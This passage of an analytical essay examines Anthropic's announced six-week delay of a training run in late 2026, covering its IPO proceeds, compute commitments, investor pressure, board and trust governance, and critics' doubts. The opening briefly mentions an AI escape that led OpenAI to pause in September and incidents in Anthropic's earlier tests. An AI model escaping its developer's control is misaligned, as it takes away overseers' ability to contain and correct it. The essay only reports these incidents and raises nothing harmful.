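Amodei's statement could still be true, because incidents in earlier tests can persuade a company to raise its standards without being the immediate reason it postpones a particular run. The November delay had a less obvious trigger than OpenAI's September pause, which began after an escape, but it did follow incidents in Anthropic's earlier tests.

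### The listing and the bills

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market debut. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

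The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day and fell below $83 the following week.

Anthropic needs a lot of money to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts its commitments at $895.4 billion as of 30 September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months and about half the total by 2030, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17*.

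Many of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. At $70 billion a year, the company owes about $8 billion every six weeks, even if it postpones a training run. During a delay, it can still get some value from the chips by using them to serve customers, run RL or do safety research.

One of the contracts is with a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. The payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Part of the delay may therefore have fallen in weeks when Anthropic was still waiting for chips. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose January for this reason, but the overlap would matter to anyone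 estimating how much it gave up by delaying.

Revenue has to grow quickly to meet these bills. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it reached $16.96 billion. Anthropic also went from a small operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect a full year of positive free cash flow before 2030.

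The slower quarter also suggests that falling behind can cost a company revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion. Other things may have helped, but customers seem to notice which company has the better model, so a long pause could cost more revenue than DeLong's argument about the AI market implies.

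Even so, Anthropic could easily afford a six-week delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. Together, these sums were more than three times the next year's computing bill. An open-ended stop would be much harder to reconcile with the payments due by 2030.

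### How investors can press for speed

Long before the listing, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that this made even simple restraints hard to impose.

Even if every public investor in Anthropic wanted Amodei to start the training run early, they couldn't outvote the company's seven co-founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google around 13%, but thezvi reports that they receive non-voting shares.

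They can sell, though. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing shares and reduces the wealth of employees whom rivals are trying to hire. Investors also have alternatives. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post, describes a much more serious hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its main arguments for a model's safety no longer hold. It stops work under its current policy and loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day. Over six weeks that would come to $84 billion, or about 6% of its value at the end of the first day's trading. The figure is a guess, but the post plausibly warns that managers under that much pressure might choose the cheapest repair that makes the warning signs disappear, even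 if the underlying fault remains.

Pressure from investors can also begin before a company lists, because a company about to sell shares has an unusually strong reason to show that it isn't falling behind. On 19 September, a week after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later. However, the sources described pressure from a competitor, and Anthropic may have planned the model long before.

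Anthropic's prospectus made speed part of its business plan. In thezvi's reading, the core of that plan is recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic argues it will lose to its rivals. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic wouldn't pace its development alone. The November delay and the 14-day wait are modest exceptions to that conclusion, and the wait slightly slows the process investors have paid for.

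David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Investors who bought shares after reading this admission can't easily complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic also told them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even if this hurt its share price in the short term.

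### The directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's directors must weigh the shareholders' interests, the company's stated mission, and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The law doesn't rank the three, so a board could defend either delaying training or going ahead.

Delaware law, which governs the company, also limits who can challenge that balance in court. Shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people a dangerous model might harm can't sue on that ground. So hardly anyone could use the company's legal form to force a pause.

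Anthropic probably didn't need the legal protection of its public benefit form to delay training for six weeks. The directors of an ordinary company can postpone a project to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. The public benefit form would matter much more if the board wanted to stop for years and give up most of the company's value.

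The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, but it can't dismiss Amodei directly. If he refused to stop a training run that the trustees considered reckless, they would have to replace enough directors to form a board willing to overrule or dismiss him. By then, a short pause might no longer be useful.

According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in late October as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

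There is no public account of the Trust or the committee asking for the November delay, and Amodei presents it as the company's decision. In practice, Anthropic's caution depends mostly on its founders, who have enough votes to resist impatient shareholders but also own shares that were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

### What six weeks cost

A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, or a quarter of a six-month one. If the delay lasted 13 weeks, it would use up all of a three-month lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial".

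Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large its lead was. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index only at its most expensive setting, and Anthropic may have had a better model that it hadn't released.

The effect on revenue is just as uncertain. Suppose that annualised revenue would have kept rising by $10 billion a month, that all this growth depended on new models, and that every later model arrived six weeks late. Annualised revenue would then be about $14 billion below its previous path. The real loss should be much smaller, since existing models can attract new customers and later work may recover some of the lost time.

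Moving staff could hurt Anthropic more in the long run. A hundred people are only about 2% of the roughly 5,300 it employed at the end of September, but experienced pretraining and RL researchers are hard to replace. If they stay in safety work after January, the company's capability research will remain weaker than it would have been. Some of their safety work is worth doing for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which helps protect its trade secrets.

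### What rivals did meanwhile

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, and neither company appears to have announced a pretraining delay like Anthropic's.

Rivals had trained these models before Anthropic's delay began, so the launches don't show that they exploited it. The delay is more likely to affect competition in 2027, when the next generation of models arrives. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, also points out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI, and Google, which had disclosed no comparable pause, stood to gain the most.

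AI developers had also begun to compete on price. The Paypers reports that OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that further cuts were possible. Customers may care more about lower prices than about a training run that starts in January.

### The earlier restriction of Mythos

Anthropic had already held back one model in 2026, limiting its flaw-finding model Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

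That claim is plausible. By the time Claude Fable 5 went on general sale in June, it only matched OpenAI's best model. Had Anthropic sold Mythos widely from February, it might have had the best model on the market for months. But because its engineers kept using Mythos, the company gave up sales and reputation more than technical progress. The November delay slowed its technical progress first, and may reduce sales later.

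Outsiders also had better evidence about Mythos. Partner organisations used the model and could see that it was unusually capable, and anyone could see that it wasn't on general sale. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word only for the February starting date. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos despite the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. That breach supports the decision to improve security before training a stronger model, and it is another reason to suspect that the November delay was connected with past incidents.

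### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches makes the critics' case most fully. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. For the 14-day wait, the company also decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research, and it hasn't said that anyone will check which jobs use the new model.

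Critics also distrust the timing of Anthropic's warnings, which closely followed its confidential filing in June and its listing in November. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. A company that releases several models a year and raises money repeatedly will often publish a warning close to a release or a funding round. But even sincere warnings can benefit the company, because they advertise how powerful its product is and make it look more responsible than its rivals.

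A leaked proposal gives the critics a stronger argument. Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much stronger powers and for states to remain free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but the difference is a reason to judge the company by what it does in private as well as what it publishes.

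Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic would then have been describing an ordinary gap between runs as a delay. The public evidence can't rule this out, and the release of two new models on 9 November fits it fairly well.

The prospectus is evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in one. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic rescheduled something. The filing also described the delay to investors as a threat to revenue, which would make poor advertising. But it does not show how firm the original date was, or whether the training run would have been delayed anyway for other reasons.

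The jump in Anthropic's share price on 30 November proves little either way. The shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Based on the number of shares outstanding at the listing, that added nearly $200 billion to the company's value, far more than a six-week delay could reasonably explain. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so those funds had to buy. The price was also recovering from its fall the week before, and investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks. At most, the rise shows that the essay didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else.

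The best defence of the delay is that Anthropic made a real sacrifice without an accident or a government forcing it to. Jacob Young, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that such a public statement would be dangerous to fake, because an employee who knew that the run had started early could expose it. Anthropic's staff have already talked to reporters. Employees would be more likely to expose a secret training run, which many people would have to work on, than an exaggerated claim about the original date, since only a few managers might know that the date was never firm.

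METR could check the delay more thoroughly than a reporter could. Its researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, so they were there when the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus. In October Anthropic also agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. With access to the company's training plans and records of chip use, METR could compare the start date Anthropic originally set for the run with the day it begins. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published anything about the delay.
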